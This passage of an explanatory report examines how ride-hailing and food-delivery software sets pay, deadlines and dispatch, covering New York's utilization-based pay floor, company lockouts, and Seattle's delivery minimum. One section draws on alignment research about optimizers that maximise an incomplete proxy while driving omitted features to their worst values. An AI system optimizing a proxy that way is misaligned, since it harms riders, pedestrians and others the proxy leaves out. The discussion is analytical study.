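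The number of rider injuries caused by deadlines is much less certain. A Chinese study that Hagan-Haynes and colleagues cite found that time pressure was the most common work-related risk factor, and that injuries and deaths rose with the number of daily orders. But more orders also mean more hours on the road, whether for one rider or a whole city. In the Taiwanese audit, about 39% of the cases were apparently not the food rider's fault, even after the steep rise. A longer deadline would probably prevent fewer of those, although a slower rider has a better chance of stopping when a car pulls out.

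## Waiting time and pay in ride-hailing and delivery

Delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers who are paid per job gain from finishing one quickly only if another soon follows. How long they wait depends partly on how the company dispatches jobs and recruits workers. Some of the best evidence comes from ride-hailing, because New York City makes companies report drivers' waiting time and British drivers have used data protection law to get their own records.

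### Matching drivers with passengers

A ride-hailing driver normally carries one passenger at a time, so the software doesn't have to plan a route between several restaurants and homes. But a trip can take the driver across the city, to a place where the wait for the next passenger may be five minutes or an hour.

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the American company Lyft deals with this. (Riders are passengers, and all but one of the authors worked for Lyft.) Like Meituan's dispatch system, Lyft's collects requests and assigns them together. Every few seconds, it looks for the set of pairings with the highest total score, and Lyft calls each pairing's score its weight.

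Collecting requests before assigning drivers helps even if the only aim is a fast pickup. Suppose driver A is three minutes from a passenger and driver B is two minutes away, so the software sends B. A minute later, a second passenger asks for a ride, five minutes from B and ten from A. The two pickups now take 12 minutes in total, whereas sending A to the first passenger and B to the second would have taken 8.

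Pickup time doesn't reflect where the driver ends up after the trip. In 2018, Xu and colleagues at the Chinese company DiDi published a method that learns the value of having a driver in a given place at a given time, using the price of each completed trip as the reward. DiDi's software learned from a fixed set of past trips, and such systems may then use the same estimates for a week or so. Lyft extended the idea with software that updates its estimates continuously, and began using it in all its markets in 2021.

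Lyft's software estimates V(s), the amount that an available driver in situation s will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who logs on in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value of being there at that time is $225. The weight on a trip is

r + (1 − p) × (γᵈ·V(s′) − V(s))

where r is the expected payment for the trip, p is the chance of a cancellation, s′ is the driver's situation at the destination, and γᵈ is a discount that grows with the length of the trip, d.

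If a driver's current position is worth $100, then, ignoring cancellations and the discount, a $20 trip to a quiet suburb worth $85 scores 20 + 85 − 100 = 5. A $15 trip to a busier district worth $98 scores 15 + 98 − 100 = 13, so the software ranks it higher for this driver.

After each trip, the software adds the payment to the estimated value of the driver's new position, then moves its estimate for the starting position part of the way towards that total. It treats four seconds of idling as a very short trip that paid nothing, which slightly lowers the estimate for that place. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when there were many passengers and few drivers, the estimates rose above those of the week before.

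The formula therefore treats unpaid waiting as a missed chance to earn, which somewhat favors sending drivers where they will wait less. But it subtracts nothing for the driver's time or fuel, so a driver who waits all afternoon without getting a ride adds zero to the total, the same as one who stays at home. The formula wouldn't show that Lyft had recruited too many drivers.

Lyft tested the method for a month across all its markets, switching it on and off in periods of more than four hours because most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch. With the new method, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, passengers cancelled 3% less often, and Lyft estimated that it would gain more than $30 million a year in revenue. Azagirre and colleagues say that drivers also benefited, through millions of additional rides. They do not report hourly earnings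 or waiting time, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

They also describe r as the driver's earnings in one place and as the trip fare in others. If the company keeps a fixed percentage of every fare, the same match scores best under either definition. The choice of definition can matter a great deal when the company sets fares and pay separately, as Uber now does in Britain.

### Uber's pay and share in Britain

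Uber used to pay its British drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended the system to drivers across the country. The software now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using factors that Uber only partly discloses. Uber's chief executive told investors in early 2024 that the aim was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". That aim goes further than Lyft's estimate, which is for an average driver at a given place and time.

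In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined what happened to pay, using data that 258 drivers contributed on more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers obtained the data by working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that uses data protection law to request drivers' records from the company.

The hourly figures below compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after, adjusted for inflation. They leave out drivers' own costs, such as fuel and insurance. The other "before" figures come from earlier years, because Uber's records did not show passengers' fares between February 2022 and February 2023.

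| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Fares minus drivers' pay, per hour of trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Hourly pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work and by 3% if it doesn't. In 2021, Britain's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and ready to accept a trip, but Uber pays only from the moment a driver sets off for a pickup. Dividing pay per logged-in hour (£22.20) by pay per hour of paid work (£37.01) suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on paid work before the change. The same calculation gives 53% afterwards. If the share had stayed at 60%, pay per logged-in hour would have fallen only to about £21.54, so roughly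 four fifths of the fall came from longer waits rather than lower pay for trips. In most months after the start of 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

Uber's mean share stayed at 25% while the amount it kept per hour rose by 38%. This was possible because Uber took a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare. The mean of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber has kept £13 out of £40, or 32.5%. Binns and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the hourly amounts for inflation, which was high in those years, so the real increase may have been smaller. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

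Before the study appeared, an Uber spokesman responded to press reports that the company's share could reach 47%, saying that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the share had been stable for many years. The study's mean supports this, but an average of percentages hides what happens on expensive trips, which was the complaint.

Among 114 drivers who worked throughout the two years, hourly pay fell for 93 and rose for 21. Their average fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, although that one was 14%. They may have adjusted only one of the comparisons for inflation.

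Their finding that pay became unpredictable is weaker. They trained a simple statistical model on each year's trips and used it to predict pay in later years. The 2022 model failed completely on 2023 trips, which they take as a sign that drivers' experience had lost its value. But the 2019 model predicted pay in 2024 nearly as well as the 2023 model did. If dynamic pricing had made old knowledge useless, the 2019 model should have failed too. The 2022 data may be part of the problem, since Uber changed its records that year.

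The drivers in the study were volunteers, out of about 100,000 in the country, and people with a grievance may be more likely to ask for their data. Binns and colleagues also say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes at the time. Drivers complained that Uber had recruited thousands of newcomers. "They have no cost, but we have cost", one said. This recruitment could explain much of the waiting, because more drivers would lengthen the wait under any pricing system.

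### New York's formula, and how companies gamed it

New York City tried to make the companies pay for this waiting. A study had found that 85% of drivers for the large ride-hailing companies earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025), which regulates the trade. Since February 2019, a pay floor has set a minimum for each trip. In its original form, the formula was

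minimum pay = (miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) / U

where U is the utilization rate, the share of all drivers' logged-in time that they spend with a passenger. The commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) gives an example. If drivers log in for two million hours and carry passengers for one million, U is 50%. A trip worth $20 at the basic rates must then pay $20 / 0.5 = $40, which also covers an equal amount of time without a passenger.

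The formula gave companies a reason to reduce waiting, since a higher U means lower minimum pay. The economists who studied it for the city in 2018 expected companies to respond mainly by adding fewer new drivers. Uber and Lyft instead kept recruiting for years, then stopped some drivers from logging in when there were too many. These lockouts happened in 2019 and 2024. They could last hours or even days, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Taxi and Limousine Commission on Utilization Rates*.

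A lockout raises U without giving anyone an extra trip, because it removes waiting time from the total. The rules in force in 2024 made this especially rewarding. Each January, the commission was to calculate the industry-wide U for the previous year. If it was at least 53%, the formula used a flat 58% for the next year; otherwise it used the actual figure.

Suppose drivers log in for 2 million hours in a year and carry passengers for 1.04 million, so U is 52%. The minimum pay for the $20 trip is then $38.46. Now suppose the companies lock drivers out for 50,000 of the hours they would have spent waiting, or 2.5% of logged-in time. U rises to 1.04 / 1.95, or 53.3%, so the formula switches to 58% and the minimum falls by about 10%, to $34.48.

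| | Without lockouts | With lockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with passengers | 1.04 million | 1.04 million |
| Logged-in hours | 2.00 million | 1.95 million |
| Measured U | 52% | 53.3% |
| U used in the formula | 52% | 58% |
| Minimum for the $20 trip | $38.46 | $34.48 |

The real numbers were just as close to the threshold. From May 2023 to April 2024, the last 12 months without lockouts, U was 53.3%. A fall of less than half a percentage point in 2024 would have raised the minimum by almost 10%. The commission (2025) told a city budget hearing that the main purpose of the lockouts was to inflate the rate artificially. This is the regulator's view of the companies' motives, but the timing of the lockouts and the size of the increase the companies could avoid make it convincing. The lockouts are also a clear case of Goodhart's law, involving a measure that a regulator used to protect drivers.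 Locked-out drivers could still be waiting in their cars for work, but that time no longer counted towards the rate.

In June 2025, the commission set U at 53.3% for time-based pay and introduced a rate of 68.5% for distance-based pay. It can now change these numbers only through public rulemaking. For a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, the distance part is 7.5 × $0.85 / 0.685, or about $9.31. Adding the time part brings the minimum to about $29.07, roughly 5% more than under the 2024 rates.

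The new rules also restrict lockouts directly. A company must give drivers 72 hours' notice before refusing them access for a day, and once a driver has logged in, it must keep access open for 16 hours. Each violation carries a $500 fine. Companies may still cut off drivers without notice for misconduct or for turning down too many trips, so drivers who wait for better offers have less protection.

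Uber spokesman Josh Gold welcomed part of this change, saying that tying pay automatically to utilization had created "perverse" incentives and that the company expected no more lockouts, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. Uber had stopped taking on new drivers in early 2024 and put applicants on a waiting list, as the economists had hoped in 2018.

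Fixing the rate removes most of the reward for reporting a high U, whether it is real or faked. If the true rate fell to 48%, a minimum based on 53.3% would cover only about 90% of drivers' time, and drivers would bear the shortfall until the commission changed the fixed rate.

Companies and New York City are still fighting over access to work, including permanent removal from an app. In June 2026, Uber and Lyft sued to block a city law that they said would force them to keep dangerous drivers, according to Reuters' *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026). Uber, Instacart and Amazon are also suing over a law that requires them to be more open when they remove delivery workers, as Lebowitz (2026) reports in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*.

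### Pay floors for delivery

New York began enforcing a pay floor for delivery riders in December 2023, and Seattle's took effect the following month. New York sets an hourly rate, now $22.13 before tips, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery Services Industry*. Seattle sets a minimum for each delivery. In 2025 it was $0.45 a minute plus $0.77 a mile, or $5.20 if that was more. A delivery of 20 minutes and 4 miles had to pay at least $12.08 ($9.00 for time and $3.08 for distance). Seattle counts time from when the rider accepts the order, so waiting for an offer is unpaid, though the city set the rate per minute above its ordinary minimum wage to partly make up for this.

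The New York figures below come from the department's *Uber Eats and DoorDash Engineered a $550 Million Pay Cut* and run to June 2025. The Seattle figures come from the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026), which covers the law's first 18 months.

| | New York | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $5.05 before the floor, $21.04 after | $15.98 after expenses and before tips, counting waiting |
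| Tips | From $3.66 to $0.76 per delivery on Uber Eats and DoorDash | About 14% of earnings, compared with as much as 48.8% before |
| Orders per week | 2.6 million before, 3.3 million after | 197,148 in early 2024, 203,469 in early 2025 |

The hourly amounts are not comparable between the cities, since only Seattle's subtracts riders' expenses.

In the week that New York City began enforcing its pay floor, Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tipping option from the checkout to a screen that customers saw only after ordering. They made this change only in the city. The average tip on the two apps fell from $3.66 to $0.93 within a week. On apps that still offered tipping at checkout, the average was $2.17. News of the pay floor can't explain such a sudden drop on these two apps, though it may have led customers to tip less.

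The city responded with a law requiring a tipping option at checkout, in effect since 26 January 2026. Tips on restaurant apps rose from $1.18 per delivery in the four weeks before the law to $2.29 in the four weeks after, according to Documented's *NYC Delivery Workers Earned $104M Extra in Tips Under New City Law*. The rebound is further evidence that the screens had caused much of the fall.

Even with the lost tips, New York's riders as a group earned more. The city puts the increase in their total pay at $1.2 billion and the loss of tips at $554 million. If the $1.2 billion doesn't already account for the lost tips, riders still gained around $650 million. Hourly pay rose less when tips are included, from $11.72 to $19.26 (64%) in early data, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Worker Minimum Wage Shows Promise … For Some, Data Shows* (2024).

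The same early data showed that some riders had lost hours as the companies reorganised to become more efficient. An hourly pay floor is likely to have this effect, because a company that has to pay for waiting time has a reason to let fewer people log in. Riders who can no longer get a shift don't benefit from the higher rate, and average hourly pay figures don't include them.

Orders kept growing in New York. James Parrott, an economist who advised the city on the pay floor, told Streetsblog NYC (2025) that whatever had happened to pay had not reduced consumer demand for delivery. The figures rule out a collapse in orders, but with no comparison city, they can't show whether orders would have grown faster without the floor.

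### Did Seattle's floor raise earnings?

The Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2026) announced "significant benefits" for delivery workers. In its report, the office is more cautious and says it draws no conclusions about causes. Its records all date from after the law took effect, but they cover every rider and order on the five largest platforms, far more than earlier research had.

The report shows that riders' hourly pay is much lower when waiting time is counted. Riders averaged $30.12 for each hour they spent on deliveries, after mileage expenses for that time. For all time online, they averaged $15.98 an hour in base pay after expenses, or $19.98 with tips and bonuses. To calculate the $15.98, the report subtracts $69.06 for driving from average weekly base pay of $274.68, divides by 11.48 hours, and then divides by 1.12 to allow for other expenses.

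The report compares the $15.98 with an outside estimate that riders in Seattle earned as little as $3.17 an hour before the law. The $15.98 leaves out tips, so a dollar that moves from tips to base pay counts as a gain even though the rider is no better off.

*Delivering Higher Pay?* reaches a much less favourable conclusion. In that working paper, An, Garin and Kovak (2025) used records from Gridwise, an app that helps drivers track their earnings across platforms. They compared people who had mostly delivered in Seattle with people who had delivered elsewhere in Washington State, from about five months before the law to six months after. For the busier half of Seattle riders, the law had these effects per delivery:

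| | Average before the law | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $4.87 | +$4.09 |
| Tips | $5.12 | −$1.51 |
| Total pay, including adjustments | $10.37 | +$3.56 |

Total pay per delivery rose by about a third. But from the second month on, these riders made fewer deliveries, about 26% fewer on average over the whole period. The two changes almost exactly cancelled out (1.34 × 0.74 ≈ 0.99), and An and colleagues found no lasting effect on monthly earnings and no drop in hours worked. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, the unpaid wait between deliveries grew by roughly five minutes, and riders drove farther to reach the next pickup.

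An and colleagues explain this by free entry, meaning almost anyone can start delivering. Suppose riders make two deliveries an hour at $10 each, earning $20 an hour, about what people outside the trade could earn elsewhere. If the law raises pay to $14 a delivery, riders at first earn $28 an hour, and newcomers join until each rider makes only 1.43 deliveries an hour and earns $20 again. In the Gridwise data, newcomers were making most of Seattle's deliveries within three months. In this model, a floor on pay per delivery raises earnings only if something limits entry and customers don't cut back their orders too much.

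Customers had reason to order less because DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats added a fee of about $5 to orders in Seattle, and Uber Eats and Instacart stopped offering tips at checkout. DoorDash reported 30,000 fewer orders in the first few weeks, and Uber Eats a 30% fall, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine. DoorDash has since cited an estimate of nearly a million lost orders, according to KUOW's *Seattle says gig workers are earning more since 2022 minimum pay law*. The five largest platforms together receive about that many orders in five weeks. Orders did fall just after the law took effect, according to the city's report, so the 3.2% growth between early 2024 and early 2025 starts from a low base.

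The city objects that earlier studies relied on incomplete or self-selected data, according to GeekWire. Gridwise covers only about a tenth of platform drivers in the state and probably overrepresents the busiest ones. But its data include the months before the law and a comparison group outside Seattle, and the city's data include neither. The working paper is therefore stronger evidence of what the law caused, at least for busy drivers in the first six months. Its estimates may be too small, because the Seattle group made about half its deliveries outside the city, where the pay floor didn't apply.

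The later results are better for riders. Pay for time online rose from $15.29 an hour in early 2024 to $16.29 a year later, a 4.2% increase after inflation, and average weekly hours online fell slightly. If new riders had kept joining in large numbers, this pay should have fallen. The increase suggests the market had stabilized, but it doesn't show that riders were earning more than they would have without the law.

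Some companies may have shifted part of the cost to riders by violating the pay law. In May 2026, the Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2026) announced a settlement with the delivery company Dlivrd over alleged violations.

Seattle also gives riders a right to log in and forbids companies to penalize them for refusing offers. These rules stop companies from shortening the queue in the simplest way, by keeping people out of it. Some riders in New York lost hours after the pay floor took effect, while in Seattle more people could log in and share the waiting time.

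Delivery riders can wait less without losing access if they know in advance when there will be work. In Seattle, average pay per hour online ranged from $12.09 on one platform to $25.37 on another, which mostly offers scheduled shifts delivering packages. Hot meals are harder to schedule, but the lunch rush comes at the same time every day. A British driver similarly suggested to Binns and colleagues that Uber should advise drivers which hours to work.

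## Did the software miss its owner's aim, or serve it?

A platform loses little when a rider waits unpaid, but it can lose a customer when a meal arrives late. The harm to riders therefore has two possible explanations. The platforms may have mistakenly optimized a measure that poorly reflected their own interests. Or there may have been a conflict of interest, in which the software served the company well but harmed riders and other people on the road.

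### Evidence of a mistake

A platform that delivers fast hopes mainly that customers will order again. Mao, Ming and colleagues (2019), in *Faster Deliveries and Smarter Order Assignments for an On-Demand Meal Delivery Platform*, measured how well speed achieves this. They used a Chinese platform's records from Hangzhou for July and August 2015, covering 40,786 orders that 161 new full-time riders delivered to 20,591 customers. For each order, they compared the arrival time with the time the customer expected, usually the platform's own estimate, and looked at how soon the customer ordered again.

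A simple comparison would be misleading because a discount, for example, brings in extra orders, which makes riders late, but also makes customers order again sooner. Mao and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, looking only at differences in delivery time that came from the rider's experience and from whether the rider had delivered in that neighbourhood before. Customers couldn't see either, and the platform ignored both when it assigned orders. Thirty extra days of experience saved about 5 minutes per order, and knowing the neighbourhood saved about 3.

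| Arriving 10 minutes sooner | Extra orders per customer per month |
|---|---|
| All orders, simple comparison | 0.08 |
| All orders, instrumental variables | 1.03 |
| Early orders, instrumental variables | 0.74 |
| Late orders, instrumental variables | 2.70 |

A minute saved on a late order thus seems to be worth roughly four times as much as a minute saved on an early one. The ratio is quite uncertain, though. The published test statistics imply overlapping 95% ranges of about 0.7 to 5.2 orders for the late effect and 0.2 to 1.2 for the early one. The instruments also have a weakness, because a rider is more likely to have visited a neighbourhood where people order a lot, and those customers would order again soon anyway. This could partly explain why the second estimate in the table is 13 times the first.

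The researchers then simulated 500 lunchtime situations, each with 150 orders and 150 riders, and assigned the orders in three ways.

| Goal of the dispatcher | Distance | Delivery time | On time | Extra orders per customer per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | 3.56 km | 37.4 min | 73.3% | 0.0010 |
| Shortest delivery time | 3.66 km | 36.1 min | 75.2% | 0.0095 |
| Most future orders | 3.87 km | 37.4 min | 88.7% | 0.0379 |

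The last method was bound to score highest on future orders, because the simulation scores all three methods with the estimates that this one maximizes. The on-time rate is more informative. It was 13.5 percentage points higher than with the fastest method, although the average delivery took over a minute longer. The software slows orders that have time to spare so that it can speed up late ones. Making an early order 6 minutes slower and a late one 5 minutes faster adds a minute to total delivery time, but the late order now arrives on time. In the 2025 version by Mao and colleagues, maximizing future orders also beat minimizing delay.

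The platform's managers didn't know about the difference between early and late minutes until the researchers told them. This is good evidence that a company can run a dispatch system without knowing how its measures relate to its revenue, but the evidence comes from one platform in 2015. Meituan's later software scored lateness past the deadline, so it already treated late minutes differently from early ones, and this mistake can't explain Meituan's short deadlines.

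Some deadlines may also have been tighter than the platforms needed to keep customers. *Delivery time reliability in on-demand food delivery*, a study of consumers' preferences, found that long expected delivery times put customers off much less at peak hours or when the restaurant was far away. Riders described severe pressure in the same two situations. If the finding applies to the Chinese platforms, they could have allowed more time on many of those orders without losing much business.

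Correcting a company's mistake doesn't necessarily help riders, however. In the simulation by Mao and colleagues, the dispatch algorithm that led to the most future orders sent riders about 9% farther than the one that minimized distance, though fewer riders would have been late, which matters where lateness is penalized.

### Evidence of a conflict of interest

Meituan has strong reasons to keep delivery costs low. In 2021, it took in 54.2 billion yuan in delivery fees but spent 68.2 billion on 14.4 billion deliveries, losing about one yuan on each, according to *美团被撞了一下腰* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Commissions, advertising and other income turned this loss into a 6.2 billion yuan profit on food delivery. Most delivery costs presumably go on riders, and cutting total delivery costs by 10% would have more than doubled that profit.

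Speed is also worth little per order. Mao and colleagues estimated that Meituan would take in about $122 million more per quarter if its deliveries were 10 minutes faster. Meituan handled 2.085 billion orders in the quarter they used, so the gain is about six US cents per order in revenue, not profit. If the company paid riders even six cents more per order for the extra effort and danger, the faster service would lose money. The estimate is very rough because it applies results from Hangzhou in 2015 to the whole country, but it suggests that Meituan would profit from this much extra speed only if someone else bore most of the burden.

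Better dispatch can also create a gain for the company and its riders to divide. The University of Southern Denmark describes a model that researchers tested on more than 650,000 Meituan orders. In busy periods it needed up to 6% fewer riders per order than the platform's own method, with more than 95% of orders on time. Riders can then deliver more orders an hour and earn more if the fee per order stays the same, but if the platform lowers the fee, it keeps the gain. Meituan credited its own software with savings on payments to riders, which is consistent with the company keeping some of the gain.

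Competition pushes in the same direction. In the price war of 2025 and 2026, Meituan, Alibaba and JD.com fought for customers with discounts, and the industry spent more than 200 billion yuan, according to 每经网. Huxiu cites estimates that Meituan had about two thirds of the market in 2024. At the height of the discounts, it still had more than half of all orders. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meituan Swings Back to Profit in Q3 as the Delivery Price War Cools* that the company had a net loss of 18.63 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 and a profit of 2.07 billion a year later. By then, marketing spending had fallen by 20% at Meituan, 38% at Alibaba and 26% at JD.com, according to CFi.CN's *外卖即时零售盈利修复启动* (2026).

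The companies evidently believed that customers would switch for a better deal, so a platform that lengthened its deadlines alone had reason to fear losing them. But the price war makes it hard to argue that the industry couldn't afford to treat riders better. The 200 billion yuan would have covered Meituan's delivery costs at their 2021 level for almost three years. These figures are evidence of the companies' priorities, but they don't show what happened to deadlines during the price war or whether riders had to hurry more.

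### Rewards for what the company can measure

Economists worked on a similar problem long before delivery apps existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker who has several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. The worker's pay is

pay = αx + β

where x is measured performance, β is a fixed wage and α is the strength of the reward. In one of their examples, a builder renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If α is above zero, the builder in the model puts all effort into finishing on time and none into the rest. The best contract therefore has α = 0, which means a fixed wage, even if the homeowner could reward punctuality.

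This result depends on three assumptions: the worker can move effort freely between tasks, will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, and has an unmeasured task without which the job is worthless to the employer. For a rider, the measured task is punctuality and the unmeasured one is care on the road. The first assumption fits well, since a rider watching the clock has less attention for traffic. The second is also plausible, because some platforms pay riders by the hour and still get meals delivered.

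The third assumption is the doubtful one. A delivered meal is worth the same to the platform whether the ride was dangerous or safe, unless the platform pays for crashes. If it doesn't, nothing in the model suggests that the platform would be better off paying a fixed wage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also give an argument for piece pay. Contractors, unlike employees, own their equipment and so have their own reasons to look after it. A firm can therefore reward contractors strongly for output, and may need to, or they will be too cautious. This could be why a magazine pays a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary. Riders typically supply their own e-bikes and want to avoid injury, so piece pay may just balance the caution they already have.

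But this arrangement is best only for the two parties to the contract, which leaves out pedestrians. Even for those two, it is best only if riders understand the danger and would refuse work that paid too little for it. A rider in the first month is unlikely to know the odds of a serious injury. Pay in the model also rises smoothly with performance, whereas a Chinese station rider who went one late order over the limit could face a deduction on every order that month.

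### When an incomplete proxy does unlimited damage

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pointed out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that software designers, like people who write contracts, have to turn what they want into rules or rewards, and some of it gets left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such an omission is disastrous.

In their model, a person cares about L features of the world but gives a robot a proxy that covers only J of them. The features compete for limited resources, and the robot keeps improving the proxy. If this process settles, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further to improve the proxy.

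The lowest possible value might still be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which the person's total utility U instead falls below any given level. For every level u, the set of possible states with U ≥ u must be compact, which here roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted feature must also be able to fall low enough.

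Suppose that cutting every deadline by m minutes benefits customers by 6m and harms riders by m². The net benefit, 6m − m², peaks at 9 when the cut is 3 minutes, then falls to 0 at 6 minutes and −40 at 10. Dispatch software that optimized only the customers' benefit would keep cutting deadlines, and the net benefit would fall without limit.

In practice, there are limits to how far a company can cut delivery times. Police can stop riders who break traffic laws. Exhausted riders slow down, which eventually lowers the on-time rate. Riders can also quit, and if enough do, orders go undelivered, which every platform notices. If riders in the example started leaving in large numbers after a cut of 5 minutes, the company would have to stop there, with a total value of 5. That is worse than 9 but far from disastrous, so the theorem's unlimited loss is unrealistic for delivery as a whole.

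However, these limits may take effect only after a lot of harm. Many riders in China rode e-bikes well above the legal speed, so the law only weakly limited how fast they went. Workers who quit put little pressure on a platform when it can easily replace them. And riders can still die in crashes even if the damage to the industry as a whole is limited.

The theorem's other assumptions only partly fit delivery. It requires a proxy that never changes, but Meituan changed its objective during COVID-19. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes can make optimization beneficial again, provided that each new proxy covers the features that matter most at the time and the robot doesn't change the world too fast between updates. Another remedy is to let the robot improve the proxy only while the omitted features stay constant. A platform could apply both remedies by shortening deadlines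 in small steps and stopping if injuries rose.

But in the model, the person who sets the proxy also values the things it leaves out. A platform's managers may not value those things, or may not value them enough to give up profit. If so, they could update the objective every week and never add injuries to it.

### Managers' choices and unreviewed effects

Blaming "the algorithm" can hide the people who made the decisions. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, uses the term "agency laundering" for obscuring one's moral responsibility by having a technology take an action and letting it deflect demands for an explanation. The objection has force in food delivery, where managers sent the notices to speed up, and somebody at the platforms set the late penalties and decided how much punctuality should count. A company leaves these people out when it tells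 a rider that the system calculated the deadline.

But software can also turn a small choice into a large effect that nobody reviewed. An engineer who bases delivery times on walking directions may be thinking only about convenience, yet the choice can send riders across a country against the traffic. The Hangzhou managers' ignorance about late deliveries shows that the people in charge may not understand even how the software affects their own business.

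This reply works only until someone reports the problem. Xiao Lin, the rider whose customers saw earlier delivery times than he did, complained to Meituan for almost four years. Even if the company didn't know about the mismatch at the start, it could have known by the end of the first month.

### Who has a reason to fix the problem

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes between direct alignment, which is whether an AI system achieves its operator's goals, and social alignment, which also takes into account its effects on other people. Better engineering can solve direct alignment problems, but social alignment problems usually involve a conflict of interest, so they require rules and someone to enforce them. Dispatch systems have had both kinds of problem.

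| Fault | Who loses | Company's own reason to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Directions through a wall | Rider, customer and platform | Strong |
| Early and late minutes count the same | Customer and platform | Strong |
| Unpaid waits at slow restaurants | Mainly the rider | Weak, unless other orders are late too |
| Injuries from hurrying | Rider, family and other road users | Depends on who pays |

A company will probably fix the first two once it understands them, and may need only a good engineer with the right data. Better data on injuries won't be enough if the company gains from the deadlines that cause them. It would take a law, a strike, bad publicity or a bill for the hospital costs to make the company change. How long a fault lasts after riders report it is therefore a clue to which kind it is, but not a very reliable one, because large companies can also be slow to fix things that cost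 them money.

Competition can also keep deadlines short even if every platform would prefer longer ones, with fewer accidents and less bad publicity, because each fears losing customers if it goes first. In that case, a rule that applied to all of them would help the companies as well as the riders. The three big Chinese platforms announced their red-light change in the same month, as one would expect if none of them had wanted to do it alone.

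## How riders and drivers make objections heard

Riders usually notice a fault in the software, such as a map that routes them through a wall, before anyone at the platform does, but it is harder for them to tell someone who can fix it. Chen Guojiang, a rider who organised other riders in Beijing, wanted to talk to the platform, "not with customer service, but with the person who makes the rules". *中国外卖行业研究报告* (2023), a report on the delivery industry by the Hong Kong labour-rights group China Labour Bulletin, opens with this remark.

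### Appeals, refusals and quitting

A rider who thinks a penalty is unfair normally appeals in the app first. An appeal describes a problem with one order, such as a slow kitchen or a wrong address, and the agent who reads it can usually only cancel the penalty. The deadline doesn't change, so the next rider on the same route has the same problem. Xiao Lin called Meituan every month for almost four years about mismatched delivery times. Ele.me announced a change the day after *Renwu* published its investigation.

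Riders also have less chance to be heard than customers do. Chen Long, a sociologist cited by China Labour Bulletin, describes a system in which customers rate riders, riders can hardly respond, and a bad review costs far more than a good one earns. In a survey cited in the same report, 55% of riders said they were fined at least once a month. One rider's 2019 payslip showed about 5,000 yuan in delivery pay, but deductions left the rider owing the company 1,500 yuan.

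Some riders have nobody to appeal to. Just Eat riders in Britain reported automated dismissals with no right of appeal, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK*. *플랫폼노동과 데이터 개방*, by Koo Gyo-hyun of the Rider Union, reports that a company in South Korea blocked one rider for four months from the chat account that was the rider's only way to contact it. The company offered an explanation only after the union complained. Ele.me promised in January 2025 to answer appeals within 48 hours, which should help riders who dispute a fine but doesn't get their complaints to the engineers.

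Riders can also object by turning work down, but the platform may misread this as a lack of interest in work. Ele.me warned on a help page in one of its rider apps that if riders often transferred orders to others, the system would record that they did not currently need orders and send them fewer. A rider might transfer an order because of a full box, a flat tyre or a route that can't be ridden legally. The software treats all these reasons the same way, so a rider who was trying to avoid a dangerous delivery loses income.

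Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied a large Asian ride-hailing platform whose software suggests where drivers should wait for passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow a suggestion that conflicted with their own experience of that place and time. A record that a driver ignored a suggestion doesn't show whether the driver knew something the software didn't or put too much weight on one bad experience.

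Riders who quit give the platform even less information. In The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*, a 24-year-old Meituan rider in Guiyang said he was leaving because a customer complaint had cost him $72, about three days' pay. Unless somebody asks why a rider left, the platform knows only that he has stopped logging in. It can also ignore departures as long as replacements keep coming. Meituan took on 336,000 new riders in two months in early 2020, many of them laid-off factory workers.

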